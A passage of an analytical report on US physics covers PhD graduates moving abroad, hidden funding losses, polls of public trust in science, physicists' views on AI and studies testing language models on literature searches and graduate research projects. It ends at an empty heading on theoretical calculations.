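AIP's *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US* (Mulvey, 2026) reports that 29% of non-citizens who earned US physics PhDs in the 2024–25 academic year were living abroad the following winter, compared with 16% of the previous year's graduates. This was the largest single-year rise for non-citizens in AIP's usable records, which begin in 1996–97. The share among US citizens rose from 9% to almost 12%.

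AIP's survey of new graduates is stricter than its survey of society members. Departments send AIP the names and email addresses of their new graduates, and AIP writes to them. If a graduate does not reply after several attempts, AIP asks their former adviser. The adviser usually knows where a recent student went, so people who have moved abroad are less likely to be missing from the results.

Mulvey writes that changes in funding and visa policy have "certainly" influenced the rise, although AIP did not ask graduates why they left. The timing makes this likely for the non-citizens. The 2023–24 graduates had mostly settled into their first jobs before Trump took office, while the 2024–25 graduates were looking for work as agencies cut grants and visa rules tightened.

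The timing of the increase among US citizens fits the new policies less well. The share who went abroad had already risen from 5% of those who graduated in 2022–23 to 9% before the policies could have affected many people, and it then rose by about three more points. Something else must have caused at least part of the increase, perhaps better job offers in other countries or ordinary variation in a small group.

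The non-citizens' figure also varies a lot from year to year. Dan Gross, a professor at Duke University, pointed out in Zhang's *Physics PhDs Are Leaving the US at a Record-high Rate* (2026) that it had been nearly as high at times during the past 30 years. He wanted another year or two of data before drawing a conclusion.

Departures may well increase further. Among foreign physics and astronomy PhDs who graduated in 2023 and 2024 and stayed in the US, 82% used a program called Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign graduates work for a limited time on their student visas. The administration has considered charging $100,000 for it, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Graduates who could not find an employer willing to pay would have to leave or find another visa.

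Actual departures have changed less than young scientists' stated plans. If half of new physics PhDs were non-citizens, the share of all new physics PhDs living abroad would have risen by about eight points, from 12% to 20%. The share of young biomedical researchers who thought they would probably stay in the US fell by 21 points in six months. These figures cover different fields and measure different things.

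Many physicists who move abroad take a temporary research post there before applying for permanent jobs at home, so a record made one winter after graduation does not show whether they have left for good.

### Losses that leave no record

An award count includes only successful proposals, so it doesn't show whether scientists who expect to be turned down have stopped applying. Their absence can make a funding agency look more generous than it is. If the agency cuts its grants from 100 to 70 while discouragement reduces proposals from 400 to 280, the success rate stays at 25%.

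Delays are also hard to see in yearly totals. One university told Agarwal that its successful NSF proposals now took an average of 395 days to become grants. Those eventually appear in NSF's records like any other grants, but the research group may have lost people while waiting. NSF told a researcher at another university that it would fund two proposals in spring 2025. The money never came, and the researcher let go a senior postdoc and a full-time staff member. No database lists those two grants as terminated, because NSF never made them. In AIP's survey, though, the researcher could reasonably have reported losing funding for planned work.

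Other groups have kept going on money from their universities, which often cover gaps of a few months between grants. A laboratory supported this way looks the same from outside as one with a new award. Several of Agarwal's universities reported that their reserves for this were running out. Joshua Rosenbloom, an economist at Iowa State University, told Zhang that institutions are more willing to spend savings when they believe a shortage is temporary. If they cannot tell whether the cuts will last, they may close a group they could have afforded to keep.

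Nearly all of these records omit people's reasons. An enrollment table doesn't show whether a student is absent because the department could not afford to take them or because they preferred to study in Germany, and a graduate living abroad may have been refused a visa, received a better offer or moved for a partner's job. AIP's researchers have begun collecting first-hand accounts for its historical archive from scientists, students and staff whose careers the changes have affected. Contributors can remain anonymous or keep their stories closed for five years.

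## Polls of public trust in science

Sixty-one percent of AIP's respondents chose public trust in science as one of the most important issues, but the survey polled scientists, so it does not measure how much the public trusts them. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports an October 2025 Pew Research Center poll in which 77% of US adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists and 61% thought science had had a mostly positive effect on society.

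### How Pew measures confidence in scientists

Pew asked how much confidence people had in various groups "to act in the best interests of the public". For scientists, 28% answered "a great deal", 49% "a fair amount", 19% "not too much" and 3% "no confidence at all". The question is more about scientists' motives than their competence, so someone might trust physicists' measurements and still doubt that they put the public first.

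The question also didn't specify a field, so many people may have been thinking of vaccines or climate change rather than astronomy. Pew did not ask about physicists, but it asked the other half of its sample about medical scientists, and 79% were confident in them.

Pew recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. Of the 5,866 panel members it invited to this poll, 87% took part. About half of them (2,565 people) got the question about scientists, which gives a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. But the response rate was only 3% counting everyone who had earlier declined to join the panel or dropped out. Pew weights the answers to match the US population on age, education, party, 2024 vote and other characteristics. People who distrust institutions may also refuse to answer polls, though, so the 77% could be somewhat too high. Changes over time are more reliable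 if this bias stays about the same from year to year.

### The trend since before the pandemic

The table shows the share of people with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. The party columns include independents who lean toward that party.

| Date | All US adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 86% | 82% | 91% |
| April 2020 | 87% | 85% | 91% |
| December 2021 | 77% | 63% | 90% |
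| October 2023 | 73% | 61% | 86% |
| October 2024 | 76% | 66% | 88% |
| October 2025 | 77% | 65% | 90% |

Americans' confidence in scientists is nine points lower than in January 2019, the last poll before the pandemic. But it is almost the same as in 2016, the first year in the full results from Pew Research Center (2026), when it was 76%. Whether confidence has fallen depends on the starting year. Part of the rise between 2016 and 2019 may be due to changes in Pew's methods, since it accepted some answers by mail in early 2016 and began recruiting by address in 2018.

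Opinion of science itself followed a similar path. The share who thought its effect on society was mostly positive fell from 73% in 2019 to 57% in 2023, then rose to 61%. In 2025, 31% thought the positive and negative effects were equal, and only 7% thought science had done more harm than good.

Between April 2020 and autumn 2023, confidence in scientists fell by 14 points, while confidence also fell in elected officials (by 11 points) and police officers (by 9). In *The surprising truth about trust in science* (Pearson, 2026), Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies science communication at the University of Pennsylvania, describes "an institutional crisis that is being reflected in science". Scientists still top Pew's list, about level with the military (75%) and far above journalists (47%) and elected officials (27%).

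### The gap between Republicans and Democrats

Almost all of the fall since 2019 was among Republicans. The gap between the parties grew from 9 points to 25, and it is wider for strong confidence. In 2019, 43% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans had a great deal of confidence in scientists. By 2025, the share was 44% among Democrats and had halved to 13% among Republicans.

The General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about the scientific community since 1973, shows the same drop slightly later. According to AP-NORC's *Major declines in the public's confidence in science*, the share with a great deal of confidence was 48% in 2018 and 2021 but fell to 39% in 2022, mainly because of a decline among Republicans. Pearson dates the partisan gap in the survey to between 2005 and 2010, before the pandemic. *The widening political divide over science*, a preprint that follows the series to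 2024, found falling confidence among conservatives, Republicans and people who regularly attend religious services.

James Druckman, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, told Pearson that part of the gap comes from people changing parties. Religious people, who have long trusted science less, moved toward the Republicans, and university graduates moved toward the Democrats. This can open a gap without anyone changing their mind about science. Suppose two parties each have 100 members, 80 of whom trust scientists. If ten trusting members of the first party swap places with ten distrustful members of the second, trust falls to 70% in the first and rises to 90% in the second, but the average stays at 80%.

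Party-switching explains a slow divergence over decades better than it explains the pandemic years. Republican confidence fell by 22 points in the 20 months after April 2020, too fast for party-switching to account for the drop, and the national average fell too. Many Republicans must have changed their minds about scientists. Jamieson argues that people often object more to the regulations that follow from a scientific finding than to the finding itself, which fits a period of lockdowns and mask rules.

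### Polls published since Pew's

Verasight's *How much trust people place in science and scientists* (2026) reports a more recent poll than Pew's, taken in early May 2026. Of 1,000 US adults, 68% agreed at least somewhat that they trusted science and scientists, 19% neither agreed nor disagreed, and about 13% disagreed. Pew offered no neutral answer, so the 68% does not show a fall from Pew's 77%. Among Verasight's respondents who took a side, 84% agreed.

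The largest new study is the Global Monitor from Wellcome (2026), a British foundation that funds health research. It was published in October 2026 and covers more than 140,000 people in 140 countries, interviewed in 2025. Worldwide, 72% had some or a lot of trust in science, down from 80% in 2020 and 77% in 2018, according to CIDRAP's *Trust in science ‘under pressure,’ global survey finds*.

The United States did better than most countries on trust in science. Salisbury reported in *Around the World, Trust in Science Is Falling* that 52% of Americans trusted science "a lot", twice the worldwide share of 26%. Between 2018 and 2025, the share of Americans who thought science benefited most people in their country rose from 48% to 57%, while the equivalent worldwide share fell. But religious and nonreligious Americans differed by 24 points on this question, compared with an average of 5 points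 in high-income countries.

### Why scientists may worry when trust is high

The Trump administration has cited declining trust as a reason to change science policy. In a 2025 executive order, Trump wrote that confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest "has fallen significantly" over five years. Pew's surveys support this. The share of Americans with such confidence fell from 87% in April 2020, the pandemic peak, to 76% in October 2024. Only 33% had the same confidence in elected officials in 2024. Scientists who think public trust is fairly high could still be alarmed that its decline is being used to justify political control of grants.

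The party gap matters more for budgets than the national average because Republicans hold the White House and lead both chambers of Congress. Kennedy and Kikuchi found that 76% of Republicans and 93% of Democrats considered government investment in research worthwhile. The gap doubled when Pew asked whether that investment was essential, with 79% of Democrats but only 45% of Republicans saying it was. Fifty-four percent of Republicans expected private investment to produce enough progress without government money. Republican legislators can therefore find support among their party's voters for either cutting or protecting NSF. Congress rejected most of Trump's proposed cuts for FY 2026 despite the gap in trust.

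Support for research in general may also hide doubts about the kind many physicists do. NORC's *Americans' Evolving Views on Science* (2025) found a modest rise in trust in scientific inquiry but a "notable decline" in support for federally funded research without immediate benefits, which includes much of astronomy and particle physics. Pew's poll from the same autumn seems to contradict this, since the share of adults who considered government research worthwhile rose from 78% in 2023 to 84%. But Pew asked whether research was worthwhile "for society over time", which prompts people to think of eventual benefits. NORC compared a new survey on its own panel with earlier answers from the General Social Survey, so part of the decline may come from the change of method.

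Trusting scientists is also different from wanting them to influence policy. Pew Research Center's *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking* (2024) found Democrats far more supportive than Republicans of scientists taking an active part in policymaking. Overall, 76% of adults had confidence in scientists and 51% wanted them to take an active role in policy debates, according to SSTI, so at least a quarter of adults trusted scientists but did not want them to take that role. A physicist who briefs Congress or campaigns against the draft grant rule might reasonably call that a problem of public trust, even though Pew would count those people as confident in scientists.

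### Whether federal policy lowered public trust

In the SciOPS survey of academic scientists, 84% thought the Trump administration's policies had hurt public trust in science, and 85% thought they had harmed public perceptions of scientists' integrity, according to Techdirt. But Pew's two polls found no fall in public confidence in scientists, which was 76% three months before Trump returned to office and 77% nine months after. Confidence changed by two points or less in either party. Sampling error could have hidden a fall of one or two points, but very probably not a fall of five.

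Americans seem to have changed their opinion of how American science is doing, but not their opinion of scientists. The share of Democrats who thought the US was losing ground to other countries in scientific achievement rose from 37% in 2023 to 65% in 2025, while the Republican share fell from 44% to 32%.

They also changed their opinion of the government's own experts and information. AP-NORC (2026) and the nonprofit USAFacts asked whether people trusted information from federal agencies at least a moderate amount:

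| Group | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 72% | 41% |
| Republicans | 26% | 49% |

The shift extended to health agencies. By June 2026, only 12% of Americans trusted the recommendations of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention "a great deal", according to Mogensen's *Americans’ trust in the CDC has plummeted since 2025, new poll finds* (2026). Yet a February poll of 1,650 adults found significantly more confidence in career scientists at the federal health agencies than in the agencies' leaders, according to SSRS's *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders* (2026).

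The scientists in the SciOPS survey may be right if by "trust in science" they meant trust in official scientific advice, but the polls so far do not support them if they meant trust in scientists like themselves. RAND's *Examining public trust in science* criticizes much of the research on this subject for mixing up trust in scientists, in institutions and in the scientific system as a whole.

Pew's steady figures do not prove that the policies had no effect, either. Confidence had risen by three points in the year before October 2024. If it would otherwise have risen by another three points, the policies might have reduced the rise by two points, too little for these polls to detect. The latest Pew figure is also more than a year old and predates the draft rule on federal grants.

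Even if trust had fallen sharply, the trend alone could not show that the funding cuts were the cause, because other things happened in the same months, including disputes over vaccines and the rapid spread of AI. Pollsters could test this better by telling a random half of their respondents about the grant terminations and then asking everyone how much they trust scientists. This experiment would show whether the news affects trust, but not how many people had heard it. RAND notes that few studies of trust in science are experiments or follow people over time.

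### What AIP's question leaves open

AIP offered "public trust in science" as a box to tick, with no explanation or follow-up question. Most people who ticked it probably saw a problem, but AIP never asked whether they thought trust was falling. Some may have believed trust had been too low for decades, while others may have thought it was high and important to protect.

AIP also did not specify whose trust it meant. Respondents could have been thinking of the whole American public, Republican voters, members of Congress or students' parents. Many respondents abroad may have had their own country in mind. In Britain, the share of people who trust science "a lot" fell from 63% in 2020 to 34% in a survey published in April 2026, according to Pearson, though 84% still had at least some trust.

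The cause is just as unclear. One physicist may blame the administration, another may blame the way health officials spoke about uncertain findings during the pandemic, and a third may blame scientists who publish results that nobody can reproduce. All three would have ticked the same box, even though each would want a different remedy. AIP let respondents comment on important issues at the end of the questionnaire, and those unpublished comments may include some of their reasons.

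## What physicists and other scientists say about AI

About 82% of the AIP respondents who explained why they had chosen AI thought it could be both beneficial and detrimental. AIP did not ask which benefits or harms they had in mind. In other surveys and in interviews, physicists have mostly valued AI for analyzing data and writing code. Their main worries have been unnoticed errors and students who never learn to do physics themselves.

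### Polls of scientists in all fields

In June 2026, *Nature* published a poll of 1,907 scientists who had chosen to take part. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Scientists Feel Super Negative About AI, New Poll Finds*, 48% felt negative about AI, 30% positive and 22% neutral. The poll also found that 63% thought the risks of using AI tools to analyze data and scientific literature outweighed the benefits. These tools include large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. While 23% thought AI was currently having a positive effect on research, 31% thought the effect was negative.

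Many of these critics use AI anyway. A quarter of respondents used it for research every day, 26% weekly and 15% monthly, while 34% never did. Since 66% used AI at least monthly and 63% saw more risk than benefit, at least 29% must be in both groups, so a high rate of use is poor evidence that scientists approve of AI. Competition may be one reason critics use it. Almost 60% of respondents believed they would fall behind without AI, and Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student in Australia, told *Nature* that researchers have no choice but to adopt some of these tools if others are using them.

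People with strong opinions were probably the most likely to answer *Nature*'s poll, so 48% may be too high for scientists in general. The wording of the question also matters. When the Microbiology Society (2026) asked respondents about AI's effect on their own research, 73% expected it to be positive and 8% negative. Someone can hold both views, for example by welcoming AI's help with their own papers while worrying about other people's use of it.

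The most favorable answers come from *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of 1,819 academics enrolled in an OpenAI plan for researchers. OpenAI, which sells AI, pays all three authors. Of the users surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Only 251 people answered these questions, and everyone in the plan was already interested in AI, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Nature*. The users also estimated that AI let them finish research tasks almost twice as fast. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville objected that people, especially AI enthusiasts, are bad at judging their own productivity.

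| Survey | Question | Favorable | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owens and colleagues | What AI can do to "our future" (only people who chose AI as an issue) | 6% | 12% |
| *Nature*, reported by Daily Caller News Foundation | Feelings about AI in general | 30% | 48% |
| *Nature*, same poll | Current effect on research | 23% | 31% |
| Microbiology Society | Effect on own research | 73% | 8% |
| Liao and colleagues | Faster discovery in own field | 98% | 2% at most |

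The surveys in the table asked different people different questions, so it is impossible to tell how much of the variation comes from each difference. But only AIP's question had an explicit "both" option, which is probably why so few of its respondents took a side.

### The Institute of Physics survey

The Institute of Physics (IOP), the society for physicists in the UK and Ireland, surveyed its community in September and October 2024 and received 700 complete responses. Three-quarters said AI offers potential benefits to physics research and innovation, and 69% said it raises concerns, so at least 44% must have said both.

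Including those who thought AI *might* have benefits or risks raises the two figures to 97% and 90%, so at least 87% saw both as possible. That is close to AIP's 82%, although IOP asked about benefits and risks separately, and it confirms that physicists can easily agree with AIP's middle answer.

IOP counted a wide range of methods as AI, including statistical techniques much older than ChatGPT, some of which particle physicists were using by the 1990s. The most common uses among its respondents were data analysis (25%), simulation (14%) and writing code or documentation (13%). AIP's option was simply "artificial intelligence", so an astronomer who ticked it could have meant software that sorts galaxy images or a chatbot that writes students' essays.

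The leading concern in the IOP survey was inaccuracy, for instance because of poor training data. In *How AI can help (and hopefully not hinder) physics*, Shears explains why this worries particle physicists like herself, who often train a neural network on simulated collisions and then use it to look for a rare particle in real data. If the simulation differs from the real detector, the network may pick out a particle that isn't there or miss one that is. Physicists can make the network less sensitive to the errors they know about, but not to errors they haven't thought of. They may then publish a wrong result with too small a margin of error.

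Respondents also worried about misuse and results that nobody can reproduce. In written comments, some objected to the electricity AI consumes, and others feared a loss of physical understanding. One predicted "a generation of 'physicists' who don't know how to do real physics", according to IOP's *Survey results*. This respondent complained that people would let AI build models instead of reasoning from first principles.

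People who had used AI in their jobs were more likely to see benefits (83% did), but the share with concerns was similar at all levels of expertise. Training may therefore make physicists more enthusiastic about AI without making them less worried. At an IOP workshop in November 2024, 40 specialists voted AI with known physical laws built into it the most promising opportunity, followed by AI that lets people see how it reaches an answer. Both would address the survey's main concerns, but participants expected the second to take about five years.

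IOP concluded that physicists care more than other scientists about the environment and losing understanding, and less about unequal access, the power of technology companies or losing creativity. The evidence for this is weak because IOP compared its members' answers with policy reports by other organizations, not with the answers of chemists or biologists to the same questions. Its survey is also two years old, and physicists interviewed in 2026 did worry about creativity.

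### How new physics graduates use AI

AIP has better data on AI use than on opinions about AI. *AI Use Among Physics Degree Recipients* (Mulvey, 2025) covers people who earned physics degrees in the 2023–24 academic year and were surveyed the following winter. Forty percent of new PhDs and 23% of new bachelor's graduates routinely used AI tools in their jobs. Among the bachelor's graduates, the share was 33% in science and technology jobs and 18% in others.

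The most common use of AI in every group was writing, debugging or improving code. PhDs in potentially permanent jobs were more likely than postdocs to use AI to generate ideas or research questions. New PhDs were twice as likely as other graduates to develop AI models.

These percentages come from 439 bachelor's graduates and 263 PhDs in AIP's regular survey of new graduates. They describe the winter of 2024–25. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the share of new graduates who use it routinely is probably much higher now.

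### AI as a tool with a responsible human

*How are physicists feeling about AI?* (APS News, 2026) reports that four attendees at APS's 2026 Global Physics Summit regularly used AI to help write code. One of them, the postdoc Abhijit Chakraborty, said a 10 to 15 minute chatbot conversation could replace four or five hours of coding. He compared AI to programming languages such as Python, which did not put scientists out of work and still leave them responsible for the output. Rachel Burley, who runs APS's journals, likewise wanted to keep "a human in the loop". APS spoke to only a few people, so the interviews show some of physicists' opinions but not how common each one is.

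Sarah Demers, who chairs Yale's physics department, is leading work on an APS policy statement about AI. She told Quanta Magazine that the principle physicists agree on most is that anyone who signs a paper is responsible for what is in it. They disagree about whether an author must understand how an AI model works. Demers thinks authors must at least have a way to validate its output.

One objection to Chakraborty's comparison is that a Python program normally does the same thing each time, while an LLM may answer the same question differently. The astrophysicist David Hogg raises this in *Why do we do astrophysics?* (2026). Hiranya Peiris of Cambridge replies in *Large language models are not the problem* (2026) that it matters only if the LLM's answer is the final product. Her group tests and reviews AI-written code, then stores a fixed version that anyone can inspect and rerun. Her reply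 works well for code, but a summary of 50 papers is harder to test.

A more practical objection is that careful checking takes time, and busy people may skip it. About 45% of users in OpenAI's survey said that having to check and correct answers limited AI's value, according to 许. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after only about a third of their requests. They may have checked other answers themselves, so this doesn't prove they were careless.

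Authors are also reluctant to disclose their use of AI. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, searched 207,111 astronomy papers for words that LLMs favor, such as "delve" and "underscore". They compared the frequency of these words in papers from before 2020, when LLM assistance was unavailable, with their frequency in 392 papers whose authors acknowledged using an LLM. They estimated that 54% of papers from 2025 showed signs of LLM use, though only 0.81% disclosed it.

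The estimate is uncertain because nobody knows how common these words would be today without LLMs. It ranges from 36% to about 80%, depending on the assumptions. Even the lowest figure is more than 40 times the share of papers with a disclosure. Many of the undisclosed uses may be harmless, since almost all authors who disclosed using an LLM wanted help with grammar, clarity or other language editing. But readers cannot tell those papers from ones in which an LLM also wrote the argument.

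Demers also objects that companies train LLMs on other people's writing, probably including her own, and that the models do not properly credit their sources. She considers attribution part of the scientific process because physicists need to know where an idea came from to judge whether it is valid. An author who verifies a calculation suggested by an LLM may still have no way to find out whose idea it was.

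### AI as a threat to training and originality

Skogvoll and Odden (2025), in *How Physics Professors Use and Frame Generative AI Tools*, interviewed 12 physics professors at a Scandinavian university in 2024. The professors used AI for coding, editing, translation and exploring unfamiliar topics, but their most common worry was that students would use it to avoid learning. Eight had switched to exams without aids, such as oral exams, or decided to keep them, and eight had asked students to declare their use of AI. One professor had hoped students would discuss physics problems with a chatbot as they might with a tutor, but found that almost none did.

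These professors were mainly concerned with coursework, but Hogg makes a broader argument about research. Astrophysics does not cure anyone, he writes, so its short-term results matter less than the people who produce them. He argues that professors should give students tasks because the students will learn from them, and that people become astrophysicists only by doing original research. He therefore sees no reason to give a task to an LLM just because it can do it "better than a graduate student."

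The argument depends on research having no direct benefit to patients or others in need. Hogg accepts that there is more room for debate about research that does have such a benefit, which would include much of medical physics. Taxpayers might also object that they fund astronomy for its discoveries. Hogg could answer that without trained astronomers, nobody would be able to judge whether a discovery was real.

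A. R. Rao of the Tata Institute in Mumbai draws the opposite conclusion about students. In *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models* (Rao, 2026), he predicts that AI will take over the routine work that postdocs and doctoral students do now. Postdoc jobs will probably disappear, and there will be fewer PhD students. He welcomes this because the present system uses many young people as cheap labor and has permanent jobs for only a few of them. He suggests that people could earn their PhDs while already employed as astrophysicists, but he doesn't explain why a university would offer a long-term job to someone who has not yet learned to do research.

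Tight budgets may lead physics professors to use AI in place of graduate students before physicists agree on whether they should. Physics departments are already admitting fewer graduate students, and professors who can no longer afford to fund one can probably still pay for an AI subscription.

Demers sees a more hopeful possibility for students, who with AI could spend less time on software bugs and start earlier on choosing good questions and working out how to answer them. A new undergraduate in her group might once have needed five months to make a meaningful plot. But she thinks it is dangerous for beginners to use an LLM as a "thought partner", because they don't know enough to notice when it goes wrong. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) says that familiarity with AI should become a standard skill, along with an understanding of the principles behind it.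 It notes that many established researchers are skeptical of AI or don't know what it can do, while junior researchers face greater financial and institutional barriers to using it.

Some scientists worry that LLMs lack originality because they favor whatever most people have written. Simona Mei, an astronomer in Paris, told APS's reporter that solving a problem sometimes depends on information that few sources repeat. Matthew Ginsberg of Google told the summit that physicists do their best work when they don't give the consensus answer, and that current LLMs were "completely incapable" of departing from it. *Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (Zabludoff, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that graduate students who tried LLMs for a class project also feared a loss of creativity.

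Ginsberg's claim was probably too strong. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), a study of AI-generated ideas in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, found that simpler models kept producing similar ideas but models trained to reason explored a wider range. None of the models suggested without prompting that an effect might not exist, which human scientists do more readily.

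Others expect people to keep deciding what is worth studying. The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz told the summit that AI had not yet mastered this, and that once someone states a problem clearly, the solution will be "almost automatic". A survey of over 600 scientists by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, suggests why such judgment may become more important. The scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Most of the study's authors work for Google, which sells AI, though the finding about the backlog does little to promote it.

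### Publishing habits as the real problem

Peiris argues that critics blame AI for faults that astronomy already had. Universities and funders reward scientists for how many papers and citations they have, so scientists publish small, poorly checked results. Professors with large grants recruit more students than they can supervise well, and they treat those students as a way to produce more papers. LLMs may speed this up, but removing them would leave the incentives in place. She would change hiring and promotion to reward quality instead of volume.

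Peiris disagrees with other astronomers partly about what limits progress. Yuan-Sen Ting argued in 2025 that astronomers have plenty of ideas but too little time to turn them into papers, in which case a faster way to write papers would help astronomy. Peiris thinks the hardest part is working out which problems are important and which papers not to write. If she is right, faster writing would mostly add papers that nobody needed.

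Some evidence supports her concern about volume. Requarth (2026), in *AI won’t fix a broken system*, makes a similar case about biology and cites a study of 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who adopted AI tools published three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics studied shrank. AI may not have caused all the difference, because ambitious or well-funded scientists may have been quicker to adopt it. Still, a young scientist who sees those numbers has a strong reason to use AI to write more.

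The extra papers could do harm even if they are, as Peiris says, "a risk of degree, not of kind". She writes that peer review was already struggling, and reviewers don't get more time when authors submit twice as many papers. Reviewers could use AI to keep up, but researchers disagree about that too. In a poll by IOP's publishing company, 41% saw benefits in using AI for peer review, up from 12% earlier, and about as many were negative, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘polarised’ over use of AI in peer review* (2025). Even if Peiris is right about the cause, limits on AI could be useful in the meantime, because changing how universities hire and promote people would take years.

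Her argument is weakest where she claims that any contribution an LLM can replicate was not scientific enough to begin with. LLMs improve from year to year, so by this standard a better model could make respectable research unscientific. Hogg assumes that models will eventually analyze data as well as people do. If they do, choosing better problems would protect only scientists whose judgment was still better than a model's. Rao's optimism has the same weakness, because he assumes AI can write papers but cannot make original discoveries, and he admits he has no rigorous proof of this.

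### Rules for using AI

Demers and Peiris would probably both have chosen AIP's middle answer, but they use AI very differently. Demers has never typed anything into ChatGPT or Claude, although her research group is experimenting with AI agents. Peiris regularly uses Claude to look for gaps in her reasoning. AIP's 82% may include many people who differ this much, so it is weak evidence of which rules physicists would accept.

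Hogg rejects two extreme policies, which he calls "let-them-cook" and "ban-and-punish". Under the first, astronomers would let LLMs do as much of the research as they could. Hogg fears this would end astrophysics as a human activity, because machines could write papers far faster than anyone could read them. He expects the second, a strict ban, to fail. He supports moderate rules but thinks they will be hard to devise and adopt.

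Peiris shares his fear of systems that design, carry out and publish research with little human oversight. For other uses, she proposes that authors disclose their use of LLMs, as they already do with other software, and be able to explain and defend every analysis in their papers. Saad and Ting's results suggest that the disclosure rule would require a large change in behavior. The rule that authors be able to explain their work would be easier to enforce, since reviewers and conference audiences can ask for explanations.

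APS expects to publish its own policy statement around spring 2027. Demers and her colleagues can easily include the principle that authors are responsible for their papers, since physicists already agree on it. It will be harder to decide how well an author must understand the AI model behind a result.

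## Tests of AI on physics and astronomy research

Researchers have begun to test AI on the tasks that physicists hope or fear it will take over, and the results depend heavily on when the model was released. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematics behind particle physics. GPT-4o (May 2024) solved 57%, GPT-5 (August 2025) solved 92%, and GPT-6.1 Sol (September 2026) solved all of them. Two detailed studies of everyday research tasks used GPT-4o and newer models that are now also out of date, so current AI would probably fail less often than these studies found.

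### The literature-review experiment

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI on eight research projects. For each project, an expert (a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic) searched the literature in the usual way and chose up to 50 important papers. Separately, students new to the project described its background and goal in at most six sentences to three mid-2025 models and asked each for up to 50 papers. The expert then judged which of the AI's choices were relevant.

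The experts chose 194 papers in all. The models' choices compare with theirs as follows:

| Model | Papers suggested | Also chosen by the expert | Relevant, but not chosen by the expert | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 219 | 17 | 118 | 84 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 157 | 18 | 119 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 325 | 11 | 157 | 157 |

Of all the papers that an expert and a model chose between them, only 2% to 5% were chosen by both. Hell and colleagues conclude that the models could not reproduce a competent expert's search. But no second expert searched the same literature, so nobody knows how much two competent people would have agreed. If a topic has 200 relevant papers and two experts each choose 25 at random, they will have about three in common, an overlap of 7%. Real experts would agree more than that on the famous papers, but perhaps not much more on the rest.

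The counting rule also lowered the overlap. Experts and models sorted their papers into four categories, such as "recent" and "highly cited", and a paper counted as shared only if both put it in the same category.

A newer model did not increase the overlap either. In July 2026, Hell and colleagues repeated one project with ChatGPT Pro 5.5, which suggested 44 papers, including four of the expert's 14. ChatGPT-4o had also found four, with 37 suggestions. The models' and experts' lists seem to differ largely because the models stayed close to the project keywords, while the experts also chose foundational papers and work from neighboring fields.

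Because the overlap was low, a physicist who relied on only one of these models would have missed most of the papers an expert considered important. An expert working alone would also have missed many relevant papers. This supports using AI for a second search, though almost half of Gemini's suggestions were not useful.

Errors in the references were a more serious problem. Hell and colleagues checked 641 references that the experts had not chosen. A third were entirely correct, 3% cited papers that do not exist, and 64% cited real papers but had at least one wrong detail, most often the first author. Gemini produced 21 of the 22 invented papers. Deep Research produced none, and 78% of its references had no errors.

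The 3% may be too low because Hell and colleagues counted a reference as a real paper if it had a working digital identifier, even if the identifier belonged to a different paper. In 54 cases, the title, first author, year and journal in the reference all differed from those of the paper with that identifier. If all 54 were invented, the share of invented papers would be 12%.

ChatGPT Pro 5.5 made no mistakes in its 40 references that the expert had not chosen. That is a clear improvement, but a model with a 5% error rate would get all 40 right about one time in eight.

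### A graduate class in fall 2025

Zabludoff and colleagues ran their class experiment at the University of Arizona, where seven first-year doctoral students used LLMs to research unsolved questions about galaxies. Most of the students were specializing in subjects other than galaxies. They used versions of ChatGPT from 4o to 5.2, Claude 4 and 4.5, and Gemini 2.5 and 3, typically for five to ten hours over the semester. Every student drafted a paper with new results, but no draft was ready to submit to a journal. About half the students thought the LLMs had saved them time.

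The models failed in four main ways:

- They struggled with complex code. In one simulation of the Milky Way, they mixed parameters from two papers and produced a physically impossible gravitational field.
- About 20% of the time, they gave false citations, links or summaries of papers.
- They could often point to a data archive but not get the data out of it. One model wrote code to download data from archives that did not exist.
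- They made simplifying assumptions without asking, and often repeated them after students had objected. When one student wanted the uncertainties of some measurements, an LLM often made them up by taking 10% of each value.

The invented uncertainties are the most worrying of these, because a plausible error bar is harder to spot as wrong than a bad link. They support the fear of unnoticed errors that physicists expressed in the IOP survey. But AI can also find errors. One student uploaded a plot from a simulation of three stars, and ChatGPT recognized from the curves that an equation in the code was wrong.

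No students did the same work without AI, so the class cannot show whether AI saved time. In *AI Cosplaying as Astrophysicists*, Huang (2026) tried to avoid the difficulty of such trials by having small LLMs play 144 astrophysicists on 2,592 tasks. With Qwen3 8B, careful use of AI helped on some tasks but sometimes failed badly on derivations. This weakness largely disappeared with DeepSeek-R1 8B. The simulated scientists got no real help and were only told to act as if they had it, so the results are weak evidence about human astronomers.

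### Calculations in theoretical physics

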